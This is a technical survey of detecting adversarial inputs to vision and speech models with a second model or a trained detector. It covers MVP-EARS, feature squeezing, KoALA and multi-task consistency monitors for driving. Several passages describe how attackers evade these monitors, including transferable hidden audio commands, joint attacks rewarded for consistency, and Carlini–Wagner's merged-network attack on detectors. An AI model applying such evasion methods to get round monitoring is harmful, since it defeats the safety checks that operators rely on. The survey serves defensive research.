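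When VGG19 was adversarially trained, even the ordinary ResNet34 gave low confidence to VGG19's wrong labels. This is surprising, since *Defense That Attacks* found that attacks on adversarially trained networks transfer better. Han and colleagues' comparison covers only pictures labelled "airplane", so it is weak evidence against that finding.

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a similar rule, which raises an alarm when the two models' probabilities differ widely. Its monitor is a triplet network, which learns to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. This different training is meant to give the monitor different weaknesses from an ordinary classifier.

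### Setting the threshold on clean data

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold, which an operator can set without having seen any attacks. For example, an operator who has 1,000 clean pictures and accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% can run both models on every picture, sort the scores, and set the threshold so that exactly 50 scores lie above it.

The result is only an estimate. With 1,000 pictures, the true false-alarm rate of such a threshold will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. A busy system might need a rate of 0.1%, and the threshold would then depend on the single highest-scoring picture. Strict thresholds therefore need much larger sets of clean pictures.

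The images used to set the threshold should also be new to both models. Networks learn the labels of their training images, so they agree on those images more than on new ones, and a threshold set on them will be too low. Feldsar and colleagues set their thresholds for 5% false alarms on training data, but two of their rules had false alarm rates of 5.9% and 7.3% on CIFAR-10 test images.

A threshold also goes out of date when the inputs change. If a camera gets a new lens or users start sending a different kind of picture, the two models may disagree more often even without an attacker.

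### Training a small classifier on both outputs

The detector built by Monteiro and colleagues learns its alarm rule from examples. It joins the ten scores from VGG16 and the ten from ResNet50 into a list of 20 numbers. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points, then decides whether the list came from a clean picture or an attacked one. The SVM can learn, for instance, that confusion between "cat" and "dog" is normal but confusion between "cat" and "truck" is suspicious.

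To make the training examples, Monteiro and colleagues drew 10,000 images at random and randomly decided whether to attack each one. For each attack, they randomly picked one of the two networks as the target and increased the distortion until that network made a mistake. This keeps each attacked image close to the original, which makes the attack harder to detect. If the attack failed or the network had already misclassified the clean image, they used the clean image instead.

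They repeated this for seven kinds of distortion. Four used gradients: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, JSMA (which changes only a few influential pixels) and DeepFool (which moves the input toward the nearest class boundary). The other three were blur and two kinds of random noise. On CIFAR-10, the SVM's accuracy was 0.91 to 0.93 for the gradient attacks and 0.94 to 0.97 for blur and noise. Results were similar on handwritten digits, where the two models were a small convolutional network and a fully connected one.

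The false-alarm rate was fairly high despite these accuracies. About half the pictures in each set were clean, so accuracy is roughly the average of the detection rate and the share of clean pictures the SVM did not flag. For JSMA, the accuracy was 0.93 and the detection rate 0.97, so the SVM flagged about 11% of clean pictures. The same calculation gives about 7% for the fast gradient sign method and 9% for DeepFool.

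That is no better than the roughly 8% expected from comparing labels. Monteiro and colleagues didn't test the label rule on the same pictures, so it is unclear how much the SVM adds. The pictures also came from the two networks' training set, so false alarms could be more common on new pictures.

The tests on unseen attacks are more impressive. Monteiro and colleagues trained the SVM on one kind of distortion and tested it on the others. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

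| Trained on | Fast gradient sign | Iterative | JSMA | DeepFool | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | – | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| DeepFool | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | – | 0.91 |
| Blur | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 | – |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

An SVM trained on any one of the gradient attacks recognised the other three almost as well as the one it was trained on. Training on blur or noise worked much worse, perhaps because those distortions have to be stronger to cause a mistake and so leave a more obvious mismatch. On the digits, an SVM trained on blur was right about DeepFool only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Developers using this design should therefore train the SVM on subtle attacks.

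Each attack in these experiments targeted and fooled one network, either VGG16 or ResNet50, and affected the other only if the perturbation transferred. The SVM therefore learned that matching outputs mean a clean picture, and an attacker who can make both networks give the same wrong answer could exploit that. The results also don't separate attacks on VGG16 from attacks on ResNet50. If VGG16 were the protected model, an attack that fooled only ResNet50 would raise an alarm without causing a wrong answer.

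### Using a much simpler second model

A second deep network can double the computation needed for each prediction. Feldsar and colleagues instead used shallow surrogates, simple models trained to imitate the protected network's predictions. They tried five types, including logistic regression, decision trees and SVMs. Because these models fit data very differently from a convolutional network, a perturbation made for the network may not affect them in the same way.

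On handwritten digits, the surrogates could work from the raw pixels. The best combination for the label rule used two surrogates and flagged a picture when both disagreed with the network. It caught 91.4% of successful attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

Simple models are too inaccurate on raw colour photographs, so for CIFAR-10 Feldsar and colleagues gave the surrogates the inputs to the protected network's last layer, compressed to 64 values. Each surrogate is thus closer to a replacement last layer than to an independent model, because any distortion the attack causes in the earlier layers reaches both the surrogate and the original last layer.

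They compared the label rule, the L1 distance and a rule that ignores the protected network's answer and flags any picture on which the surrogate's own confidence is low. They also combined the label and low-confidence rules. These are the false-alarm and detection rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Rule | False alarms | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | PGD, budget 0.2 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
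| Labels differ | 4.1 | 83.6 | 83.0 | 19.9 | 75.5 |
| L1 distance | 5.9 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 100 | 87.9 |
| Low surrogate confidence | 7.3 | 53.5 | 57.3 | 100 | 82.3 |
| Labels and confidence combined | 4.7 | 84.7 | 83.3 | 100 | about 93 |

The paper prints 98.3% for the last entry, but that doesn't fit its own summary scores, which imply 93.3%.

The rules fail on different attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool search for the smallest change that works, so they tend to stop just after the label changes. The two models then often give different labels but fairly similar scores. PGD keeps changing the input until it has used its whole budget. This probably moves the last-layer values so far towards the wrong class that the surrogate gives the same wrong label, though with unusual scores. A combined rule covers both cases and had fewer false alarms here than either rule that uses scores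 alone.

The PGD budget in this test was 0.2, or 51 of 255 brightness steps, more than six times the usual 8. Detecting every perturbation this strong is little evidence that the method can detect weaker ones.

### Comparing a model with itself

Feature squeezing needs no second model at all. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, run the protected model on the original picture and again on simplified copies of it. The simplification should remove a delicate perturbation and leave the content intact. They used three methods:

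- Reducing the colour depth, for example from 256 brightness levels to 32.
- Median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small group around it.
- Non-local smoothing, which averages patches that look alike in different parts of the picture.

The alarm score is the L1 distance between the model's scores for the original input and its scores for a copy. If there are several copies, the alarm score is the largest of these distances.

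Handwritten digits show why this can work. Reducing a digit to pure black and white turns every pixel below 0.5 into 0 and every other pixel into 1. If an attacker raises a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, it still becomes 0, so the perturbation disappears.

The more the simplification damages clean pictures, the higher the threshold must be to limit false alarms. Xu and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of at most 5%. On digits, the black-and-white copy needed a threshold of only 0.0005, because the model's scores hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the same reduction in colour depth damaged so many clean photographs that the threshold had to be 1.9997, just below the maximum of 2, and the detector caught 1.3% of attacks.

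With the best combination of methods for each dataset, feature squeezing caught 98.2% of successful attacks on digits, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, at false-alarm rates of 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. When Xu and colleagues set a stricter threshold on CIFAR-10, lowering the false-alarm rate to 1.28% to match another detector, the detection rate fell to 61.9%.

Later papers got very different results from the same method. These are detection rates for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, in per cent, including those from Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*:

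| Attack | Xu and colleagues | Feldsar and colleagues | Li and Shoukry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 20.8 | 0–3.2 | 5 |
| Repeated gradient steps (BIM or PGD) | 55.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.1–100 | 96.1 | 14 |

The studies protected different networks, used different budgets, and in some cases defined a detection differently. Feldsar and colleagues could not reproduce the original results and suspect that they generated the attacks differently. A detection rate measured on one network may not hold for another. Results on the fast gradient sign method were consistently weak, and Xu and colleagues suspect that its larger perturbations survive the simplification. An attack designed against feature squeezing has also defeated one version of it.

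KoALA, the detector built by Li and Shoukry, also uses one network but applies two decision rules to it. The network turns a picture into a list of features, p. Each class has a prototype, c, which for the CIFAR-10 network is the average list for that class's training pictures. Both rules choose the class with the nearest prototype, but they measure distance differently:

KL(c‖p) = Σᵢ cᵢ log(cᵢ / pᵢ)

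L₀(c, p) = number of features i for which |cᵢ − pᵢ| > τ · (average difference)

The KL distance responds to small shifts spread over many features. The L₀ distance counts the features that differ by an unusual amount, as set by the threshold τ, so it responds to large shifts in a few features. An attacker with a limited perturbation budget has trouble making both kinds of shift at once. KoALA raises an alarm when classifying by KL distance and classifying by L₀ distance give different classes.

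Li and Shoukry prove that, under certain conditions, no perturbation within the budget can make both rules choose the attacker's class. The main condition is that the prototypes of the true class and the attacker's class differ by enough in at least one feature. Among test pictures that met the conditions, KoALA caught every attack without a false alarm. But with CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class collection, only 510 of 5,000 pictures met the conditions at a budget of 2/255. The guarantee is also hard to use on a live input because the main condition depends on the true class, which the operator doesn't know.

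Across all test pictures at that budget, the basic version caught 81% of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network and 85% of those on CLIP. The published precision figures imply that it also flagged about 5% of clean pictures on CIFAR-10 and about 44% with CLIP. An extended version with extra features to separate the prototypes caught 97% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and flagged about 4% of clean pictures.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) is another one-model method, which looks for inconsistencies between a network's own layers.

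One-model methods need fewer resources than a separate monitor, but both answers come from the network that the attacker has studied. In *Having Second Thoughts?*, Lee and Vijayan (2024) tested how much this matters. Their system classifies a picture, uses the predicted label to search for the matching object, crops the picture around that object and classifies the crop. It flags the picture if it can't find the object or if the second label differs from the first.

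They attacked six ImageNet classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and tried every combination of first and second classifier. The system caught 37% of the attacks when ResNet18 gave both answers and 80% when ResNet50 gave the second answer instead. Five of the six classifiers caught 22% to 51% of attacks when they checked themselves, and the sixth, the vision transformer, caught 88%. Every pair of different classifiers caught 71% to 92%.

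Classifying a picture a second time also causes false alarms. In an early version that blanked out everything except the object, the classifiers changed their answers on 20% to 36% of clean pictures, depending on the classifier and the set of pictures. Many ImageNet classes are closely related, such as breeds of dog, so some of those changes were probably between similar classes. Lee and Vijayan kept some of the background in later versions, which made the second answer more accurate.

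## How does the method work when the output is a sentence or a street scene?

When an attack fools two image classifiers, they often give the same wrong label, because both are limited to a fixed list of labels. Two speech recognisers that get a recording wrong will rarely produce the same wrong sentence, and two object detectors fooled by a street scene will rarely report the same nonexistent objects. Comparing the outputs of two such models can therefore reveal some attacks even when both models are fooled.

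### Why a long output is hard to control on two models

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) point out in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that 170,000 English words allow about 10²⁶ five-word sequences. An attacker who wants a particular sequence must control every word. Olivier et al. hypothesize that a more precise goal depends on more of the attacked model's features, so the attack is more likely to need a feature that a second model lacks.

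They tested this by making an image attack harder and a speech attack easier. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the harder attack had to make the network rank k chosen labels first, in a chosen order, such as "car", then "bird", then "frog" for a picture of an aeroplane. With k = 1, the attack transferred to another network more than 30% of the time. As k increased, that rate fell close to 10%, which they treat as chance, although the attack still worked more than 95% of the time on the network it was made for.

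The easier speech attack only had to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. It transferred between five small recognisers 18% of the time on average. Earlier experiments with whole target sentences had found a transfer rate of 0%.

A monitor that compares long outputs therefore works best against an attacker who wants to change much of the output. Smaller changes transfer more easily to the second model and leave less disagreement to detect.

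### Checking one speech recogniser with others

MVP-EARS, the detector that Zeng and colleagues based on multiversion programming, protects the speech recogniser DeepSpeech 0.1.0. Up to three others transcribe the same recording: the next release, DeepSpeech 0.1.1, and two commercial services, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. In one example, the original recording contains the words "I wish you wouldn't", and the attacker has altered it to produce "a sight for sore eyes":

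| Transcript of the altered recording | Written by |
|---|---|
| A sight for sore eyes | DeepSpeech 0.1.0 (protected) |
| I wish you live | DeepSpeech 0.1.1 |
| I wish you wouldn't | Both commercial services |

Recognisers often differ on clean recordings too, so flagging every mismatch would cause frequent false alarms. MVP-EARS first replaces each word with a phonetic code, which represents how it sounds. It then compares the protected recogniser's coded transcript with each of the others using the Jaro–Winkler score, a standard measure of how similar two strings of characters are.

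For strings a and b, let m be the number of characters that match in nearly the same position, and t half the number of matching characters that are out of order. The basic score is

J = (m/|a| + m/|b| + (m − t)/m) / 3

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the strings. The final score adds a bonus for a shared opening of ℓ characters, up to four:

S = J + 0.1 · ℓ · (1 − J)

The words "there" and "their" have four matching letters out of five and share the first three, so J is 0.87 and S is 0.91. Comparing their phonetic codes, which are identical, raises S to 1. In a version that used Google and Amazon as monitors and a different similarity score, phonetic coding cut false alarms on 480 clean recordings from 38 to 3.

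An SVM then decides from the similarity scores whether the recording is adversarial. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested it on 2,400 clean recordings of people reading aloud and 2,400 adversarial ones, all of which fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0. They used Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack for 1,800 of these. The other 600 came from a black-box attack that could insert only two words. These were the results, in per cent:

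| Monitors | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56 | 0.38 | 99.50 |
| Google | 98.92 | 1.71 | 99.54 |
| Amazon | 99.71 | 0.25 | 99.66 |
| All three | 99.88 | 0.04 | 99.79 |

The high detection rates don't depend on having examples of attacks. Zeng and colleagues tested each of the three monitors alone, with a threshold set only from clean recordings and allowing up to 5% false alarms. Each monitor caught at least 99.83% of the attacks. Training the SVM on attacks mainly reduced the false alarms.

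The monitor needs to transcribe clean speech accurately. Detection accuracy fell below 80% with Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that made many mistakes on clean recordings. Kaldi's transcripts often differ from DeepSpeech's whether or not there is an attack, so a mismatch is weak evidence of one.

Running the two DeepSpeech versions in parallel added only 0.065 seconds to an average transcription time of 8.8 seconds, although it requires about twice the computation.

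False alarms would probably be much more common in a real home. Zeng and colleagues added loud noise to 118 clean recordings. People could still understand them, but the recogniser mostly got them wrong, and the monitors flagged more than 90% of them. Zeng and colleagues count these as successful detections of a crude attack, but a running tap or a television could have the same effect without an attacker.

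The similarity score also measures spelling and sound rather than meaning. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method will probably miss an attack if the inserted command closely resembles what the person said. For example, "turn on the light" and "turn off the light" have a Jaro–Winkler score of 0.97 before phonetic coding. Their threshold for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 was 0.88, so the system would probably accept this pair even if the monitor transcribed every word correctly.

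### Why a near-copy worked as a monitor

DeepSpeech 0.1.1 has the same architecture as the version it was checking, with a somewhat improved implementation. Its 99.56% accuracy as a monitor is surprising, because a retrained copy of an image classifier makes a very poor monitor.

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) found that attacks designed to make a recogniser output a chosen sentence were unlikely to transfer, even between recognisers trained with the same architecture, settings, data and random seed. They attribute this to small random differences in how graphics processors carry out the training, which can give each copy different decision boundaries.

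In MVP-EARS, the monitor, DeepSpeech 0.1.1, got the end of the sentence wrong and returned "I wish you live". The perturbation probably did affect it, but did not make it produce the attacker's sentence, so the comparison still worked.

Abdullah and colleagues expected one exception, for recognisers built by fine-tuning a public model, which means training it further on new recordings. Many companies do this with their own recordings. Fine-tuning may leave the decision boundaries mostly unchanged, so an attack made on the public model could still work on the fine-tuned one.

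### Training on attacks that did not exist yet

Zeng and colleagues expected attackers to find recordings that fooled several recognisers, and they wanted to train MVP-EARS in advance to detect them. They didn't need real recordings of this kind, because the SVM only receives similarity scores. If an attack makes DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and Google output the same command, the similarity score for that pair will be as high as on a clean recording.

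They could therefore simulate an attack by combining scores they already had. For an attack that fools both DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and Google, they took the Google score from a random clean recording and the other two scores from real attacks. The result might be 0.95 for Google, 0.45 for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and 0.50 for Amazon. They made 2,400 sets of scores for each of six combinations of fooled recognisers, all of which left at least one monitor unfooled.

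An SVM trained on one combination often failed on another. These are detection rates for attacks that fool the protected recogniser and two of the three monitors, in per cent:

| Monitors fooled in the training attacks | DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Google fooled | DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Amazon fooled | Google and Amazon fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 30.3 | 65.2 |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Google | – | 76.2 | 74.4 |
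| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Amazon | 23.1 | – | 72.1 |
| Google and Amazon | 10.1 | 16.0 | – |

Training on all three combinations together worked much better, with a detection rate of 97.9%. But the false-alarm rate was 3.47%, compared with 0.04% for the original system, probably because the SVM had learned to raise an alarm when any one of the three scores was low, so a single monitor's ordinary mistake could trigger it. An operator could write that rule by hand without inventing any attacks to train on.

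In the invented scores, each monitor is also either completely fooled or no more affected than in the existing attacks. A real attack could bring the last monitor's transcript partway towards the command and get a score in between.

### Audio attacks that do transfer

MVP-EARS relied on attacks transferring poorly between speech recognisers, which was partly due to the recognisers and attacks of the time. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputed Abdullah and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that gradient-based audio attacks could transfer.

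Olivier and colleagues then found a group of speech recognisers between which even attacks that target a whole sentence transfer. These models first go through self-supervised training on unlabelled recordings, for example by predicting hidden parts of the sound, and then learn to transcribe.

The team altered 85 recordings to fool two self-supervised speech models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, and ran them through 12 other models. Six of these were trained on the same kind of recordings as the attacked models, and their transcripts matched 50% to 81% of the attacker's target words. Two self-supervised models trained on other collections matched about 20%. The four models without self-supervised training matched 6% to 8%.

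Olivier and colleagues suggest that a recogniser trained only to transcribe can rely on a few of the many clues in speech, so two such recognisers may rely on different ones. Self-supervised training, in which a model predicts the sound itself, requires the model to learn as many clues as possible, so two models trained this way share more of them. If this is right, two self-supervised recognisers are a risky combination even if different companies trained them.

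*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a transferable attack directly against MVP-EARS. The method, ZQ-Attack, hides a command such as "open the door" in a song. It starts with a synthetic voice speaking the command and finds roughly the lowest volume at which four speech recognisers still transcribe it. It then refines the sound using all four recognisers, two convolutional and two transformer-based. It sends no queries to the target while making the recording.

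ZQ-Attack got all ten test commands past MVP-EARS, whether the system used two, three or four recognisers. Training on hypothetical attacks would not help in such a case, because such training works only when the attack fails to fool at least one recogniser.

However, Fang and colleagues counted a command as successful if at least one of its recordings worked. In a separate test on 16 open-source recognisers, an average of 65% of individual recordings succeeded. An attacker who can keep trying is therefore likely to get through, but MVP-EARS may still flag many of the attempts. People can also notice some of the attacks, since listeners with headphones recognised 23% of the commands after hearing the recordings twice.

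Later methods transfer better still, but only between some recognisers. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) improved transfer across three modern recognisers by aiming the perturbation at basic acoustic features that different architectures share. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) altered features of the speech and rebuilt the sound from them. Attacks made this way on OpenAI's Whisper-small recogniser also fooled other sizes of Whisper and some self-supervised recognisers.

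In contrast, *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found almost no transfer from CTC recognisers, which predict letters for short slices of sound, to Whisper-small. Four black-box attacks raised Whisper's word error rate by less than about 1.5 percentage points from a baseline of about 4%. Transfer may therefore be easier in one direction, as it is for some pairs of image classifiers, but the two papers used different attacks.

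The exception that Abdullah and colleagues expected has proved serious. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four public recognisers on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, and made attacks using only the public versions. The attacks raised the fine-tuned versions' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%.

A public model is therefore a risky monitor for its own fine-tuned version, but the results don't show that it would miss these attacks. Nafez and colleagues aimed only to cause errors, not to produce a chosen sentence. Two recognisers that are both fooled may still make different errors, which MVP-EARS would flag. The greater danger is an attack that makes both output the same command, which this experiment did not test.

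### Checking boxes against outlines

A self-driving car often runs several vision models on each camera image, so one can check another without an extra network. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares an object detector with an instance segmentation model. The detector draws a labelled box around each object. The segmentation model does this too, and also marks which pixels belong to the object.

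An object from one model matches an object from the other if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough. The usual measure of overlap is the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover, and Chen and colleagues suggest a minimum of 50%.

If the detector finds N_det objects, the segmentation model finds N_seg, and M of them match, the share of matched objects is M/N_det for the detector and M/N_seg for the segmentation model. The consistency score C is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which simplifies to

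C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

The score is 1 if every object has a match and 0 if none does. Here are three invented scenes:

| Scene | Detector's objects | Segmentation model's objects | Matches | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Attack that fills the detector's output with false objects | 30 | 10 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Attack that hides one pedestrian from the detector | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0.82 |

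In the second scene, the shares are 0.20 and 0.60. An ordinary average would be 0.40, but the harmonic mean is closer to the lower share, so false objects from one model bring the score down sharply.

The third attack could be the most dangerous, yet it barely changes the score. Chen and colleagues warn that a threshold as high as 0.75 would cause false alarms, and any lower threshold would miss the hidden pedestrian. MVP-EARS has the same weakness with "on" and "off", because one important difference can have little effect on a score for the whole output. An operator could add a separate alarm for any unmatched pedestrian, though natural disagreement would probably trigger it often.

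A missing object affects the score more when few other objects are in view. In a road test, Chen and colleagues drove towards a printed stop sign that carried a perturbation designed to fool the detector. The detector failed to recognise the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it and the monitor recorded an alert.

The main experiment used six detectors and five segmentation models, which gives 30 pairs. Chen and colleagues attacked each model separately on 1,000 driving images, using 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255. Every pair had an AUC above 85%, most were above 95%, and the best reached 99.9%. Weaker perturbations were harder to detect but did less damage.

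The monitor also compared well with RobustDet, a method of making a detector harder to fool. On the same hardware, the monitor processed 20 images a second, including running both models and comparing their outputs. The RobustDet detector processed 11 and still failed on most attacked images. At 20 images a second, even a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about 12 false alarms a minute.

### Why the most similar pairs did best

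The best pairs shared a type of backbone, the part of a network that turns the picture into features. Attacks also transferred most between these pairs. An attack on Faster R-CNN, a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, cut its accuracy score from 30.2 to 0.18 out of 100. The same attack cut the score of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same backbone, from 19.8 to 1.5. The score of Mask2Former, a segmentation model with a transformer backbone, fell only from 21.0 to 9.4.

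Chen and colleagues found that Mask R-CNN worked better as a monitor than Mask2Former, which would be the obvious choice if the outputs were single labels. One reason is that models with similar backbones agree more on clean images, so a low score is more unusual. The other is that, although the attack fooled both Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, Faster R-CNN reported many more false objects, especially riders and motorcycles, so few of the objects matched.

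When the backbones differ, the monitor still detects many of the real objects. Some of these match objects that the attacked model still detects, so the consistency score doesn't fall as far.

This is good evidence that a monitor with a rich output can be useful even when an attack transfers to it, but weaker evidence that similar backbones are better in general. Mask2Former was the only segmentation model without a ResNet backbone, and it predicted many objects even on clean images, so some of the apparent effect of architecture may come from this one model. The attacks also were not designed to coordinate the two models' mistakes.

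### Attacks on both driving models at once

Chen and colleagues did try coordinating the mistakes in a separate test. They began with a joint attack, which uses one perturbation to fool both models, by maximising the sum of the detector's loss and the segmentation model's loss. They then added a reward for consistency:

L = β · L_con + (1 − β) · (L_det + L_seg)

Here L_con measures how similar the two models' candidate objects are, before each model removes duplicates. The weight β sets how much the attacker cares about consistency compared with causing errors. These are the average results:

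| Attack | Detector's accuracy | Segmentation model's accuracy | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint attack | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Joint attack with consistency reward | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The consistency reward closed about a third of the gap between the joint attack's score and the clean score, and both models still failed almost completely. The monitor's AUC fell as β increased, but was still 0.95 at β = 0.995.

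That result covers only one way of attacking the monitor. The attack rewarded similar candidates, while the monitor counts matches among the final objects, so the attack optimized for something somewhat different from what the monitor checks. Chen and colleagues say that the loss function could be improved.

An attacker could also choose a false scene in advance, such as the real street without its pedestrians, and try to make both models output it. If this succeeded, the outputs would match, so the consistency score would be high. This might be easier than it sounds, because most of the scene would stay the same.

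The accuracy figures show that this test paired the detector RetinaNet, which had a transformer backbone, with Mask R-CNN, which had a ResNet-50 backbone. Chen and colleagues recommend pairs with similar backbones, which probably makes it easier to find one perturbation that steers both models in the same direction. The AUC of 0.95 for a dissimilar pair is therefore weak evidence of how the recommended pairs would do against the same attacker.

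## What if the second model is trained to recognise perturbations?

A trained detector estimates the probability that somebody has altered the picture, rather than classifying it. It gives no second label to compare with the first, so natural disagreement between classifiers no longer causes false alarms. However, developers need adversarial inputs to train it on.

### How developers train a detector

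Developers first train the protected model as usual and freeze its weights. They then attack every training image, label the clean images 0 and label the altered copies 1. This gives them a new training set, twice the size of the original and evenly split. The detector learns from it by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

L = −a · log p − (1 − a) · log(1 − p)

Here a is the label and p is the detector's probability that the input is adversarial. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for an adversarial input and 2.30 for a clean one, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

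Designs differ mainly in what the detector receives. Some detectors use the raw image, while others use the protected model's activations, which are the numbers its inner units produce while processing the image. Instead of using a separate network, designers can also add an "adversarial" class to the protected model's normal ones.

Unlike a disagreement monitor, a trained detector could in principle catch a perturbation that fools every classifier in the same way, as long as the perturbation leaves a trace the detector can recognise. It may also flag altered images that did not fool the protected model. Some operators will want these alerts, while others will count them as false alarms.

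### Early designs

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a separate network to distinguish clean images from altered ones using the raw image. Their fast-gradient-sign attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 99.1% to 2.1% on handwritten digits and from 82.8% to 15.0% on CIFAR-10. The separate network was at least 99% accurate on both collections and on a third made up of house-number photographs.

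Gong and colleagues also attacked the detector itself by applying a second perturbation to images they had already altered. The detector still flagged all of them, and they concluded that it was hard to evade. But when they applied the same perturbation to clean images, the detector flagged nearly all of those too. The second perturbation probably made every image look more altered, so the test is little evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who searches more carefully.

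Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small convolutional network as a detector to the inner layers of a 32-layer ResNet that classified 91.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Most attacks used perturbations of only one to four brightness steps. On an even mix of clean and altered images, the detector was more than 80% accurate for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate for those that pushed it below 10%. For most attacks, the detector worked best when attached to a middle layer, where the ResNet has extracted some abstract features but still has the image's full spatial detail.

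The design also worked on ten classes of larger ImageNet photographs, with at least 85% accuracy in all cases but one. The exception was a weak version of an iterative attack, on which the detector did no better than guessing. A detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack was 78% accurate on the weak one, so the weak attack's images did contain a usable signal that the detector trained on them had not learned.

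The extra class comes from Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They trained a classifier, attacked it, and trained a new one on batches that were two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial. On handwritten digits, the new classifier put at least 99.8% of fast-gradient-sign inputs with a budget of 0.2 or more in the extra class, along with 83.8% of inputs from JSMA, which changes only a few influential pixels. It also put about 0.5% of clean digits there. Unlike a separate detector, this design changes the protected model, and its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

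The extra class was less useful for Android malware. JSMA succeeded as often as before, though it had to change 5.8 features of an app on average, up from 2.3.

Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) returned to activations in *DLA*, short for dense-layer analysis. Every unit in a dense layer receives all the values from the layer before. Their system joins the activations of all the protected model's dense layers into one long list, which a six-layer "alarm model" uses to classify the input as clean or adversarial. They trained a separate alarm model for each kind of attack, using only adversarial inputs that had fooled the protected model alongside clean ones.

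They report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial. The scores were 0.975 to 0.993 on handwritten digits but only 0.727 to 0.855 on CIFAR-10. When clean and adversarial inputs are equally common, flagging every input scores 0.67, so the lower CIFAR-10 scores are poor. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 tests, the alarm models flagged about 22% of clean images and missed about 16% of attacks. The method also scored 0.960 on film reviews with swapped words and 0.820 on Carlini and Wagner's altered speech recordings.

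Two related designs give the detector different inputs. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) puts a separate detector on every inner layer and combines their results, achieving average accuracies of 92.7% and 90.5% on two datasets. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) uses the protected model's raw class scores for the image and its average scores for noisy copies of that image.

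### Ten detectors re-examined

The early results suggested that adversarial inputs have some signature. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this on ten detectors from seven papers. Three were trained detectors from Gong et al., Metzen et al. and Grosse et al. The other seven used statistics of the image or the network, or checked whether the answer stayed the same after blurring or random changes to the network.

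Carlini and Wagner first tested the detectors with their own attack, which searches for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen wrong label. At this stage they did not take the detector into account. They then designed attacks for each detector that passed this test, and for several that failed.

For a trained detector, they merged the two networks into one imaginary classifier, G. It has the protected model's N classes plus one for "adversarial":

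G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Z_F is the protected model's list of unscaled scores, and Z_D is the detector's unscaled score, which is positive when the detector would raise an alarm. Suppose the protected model's highest score is 8, for "gibbon". If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 8 = 12 and wins. If the attacker lowers the detector's score to −0.5, the extra class gets 0.5 × 8 = 4 and "gibbon" wins. An attack that makes G output "gibbon" therefore both fools the protected model and evades the detector, and an ordinary attack program can carry it out.

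These were the results for all ten. "Distortion" is the average length of the perturbation, compared with what an attacker needs when there is no detector:

| Detector | Attack made without knowledge of it | Attack made with knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | Digits: 98.5% detected | Always succeeds; distortion up 10% |
| Separate image classifier (Gong and colleagues) | Digits: 98% detected | Always succeeds; distortion up 13% |
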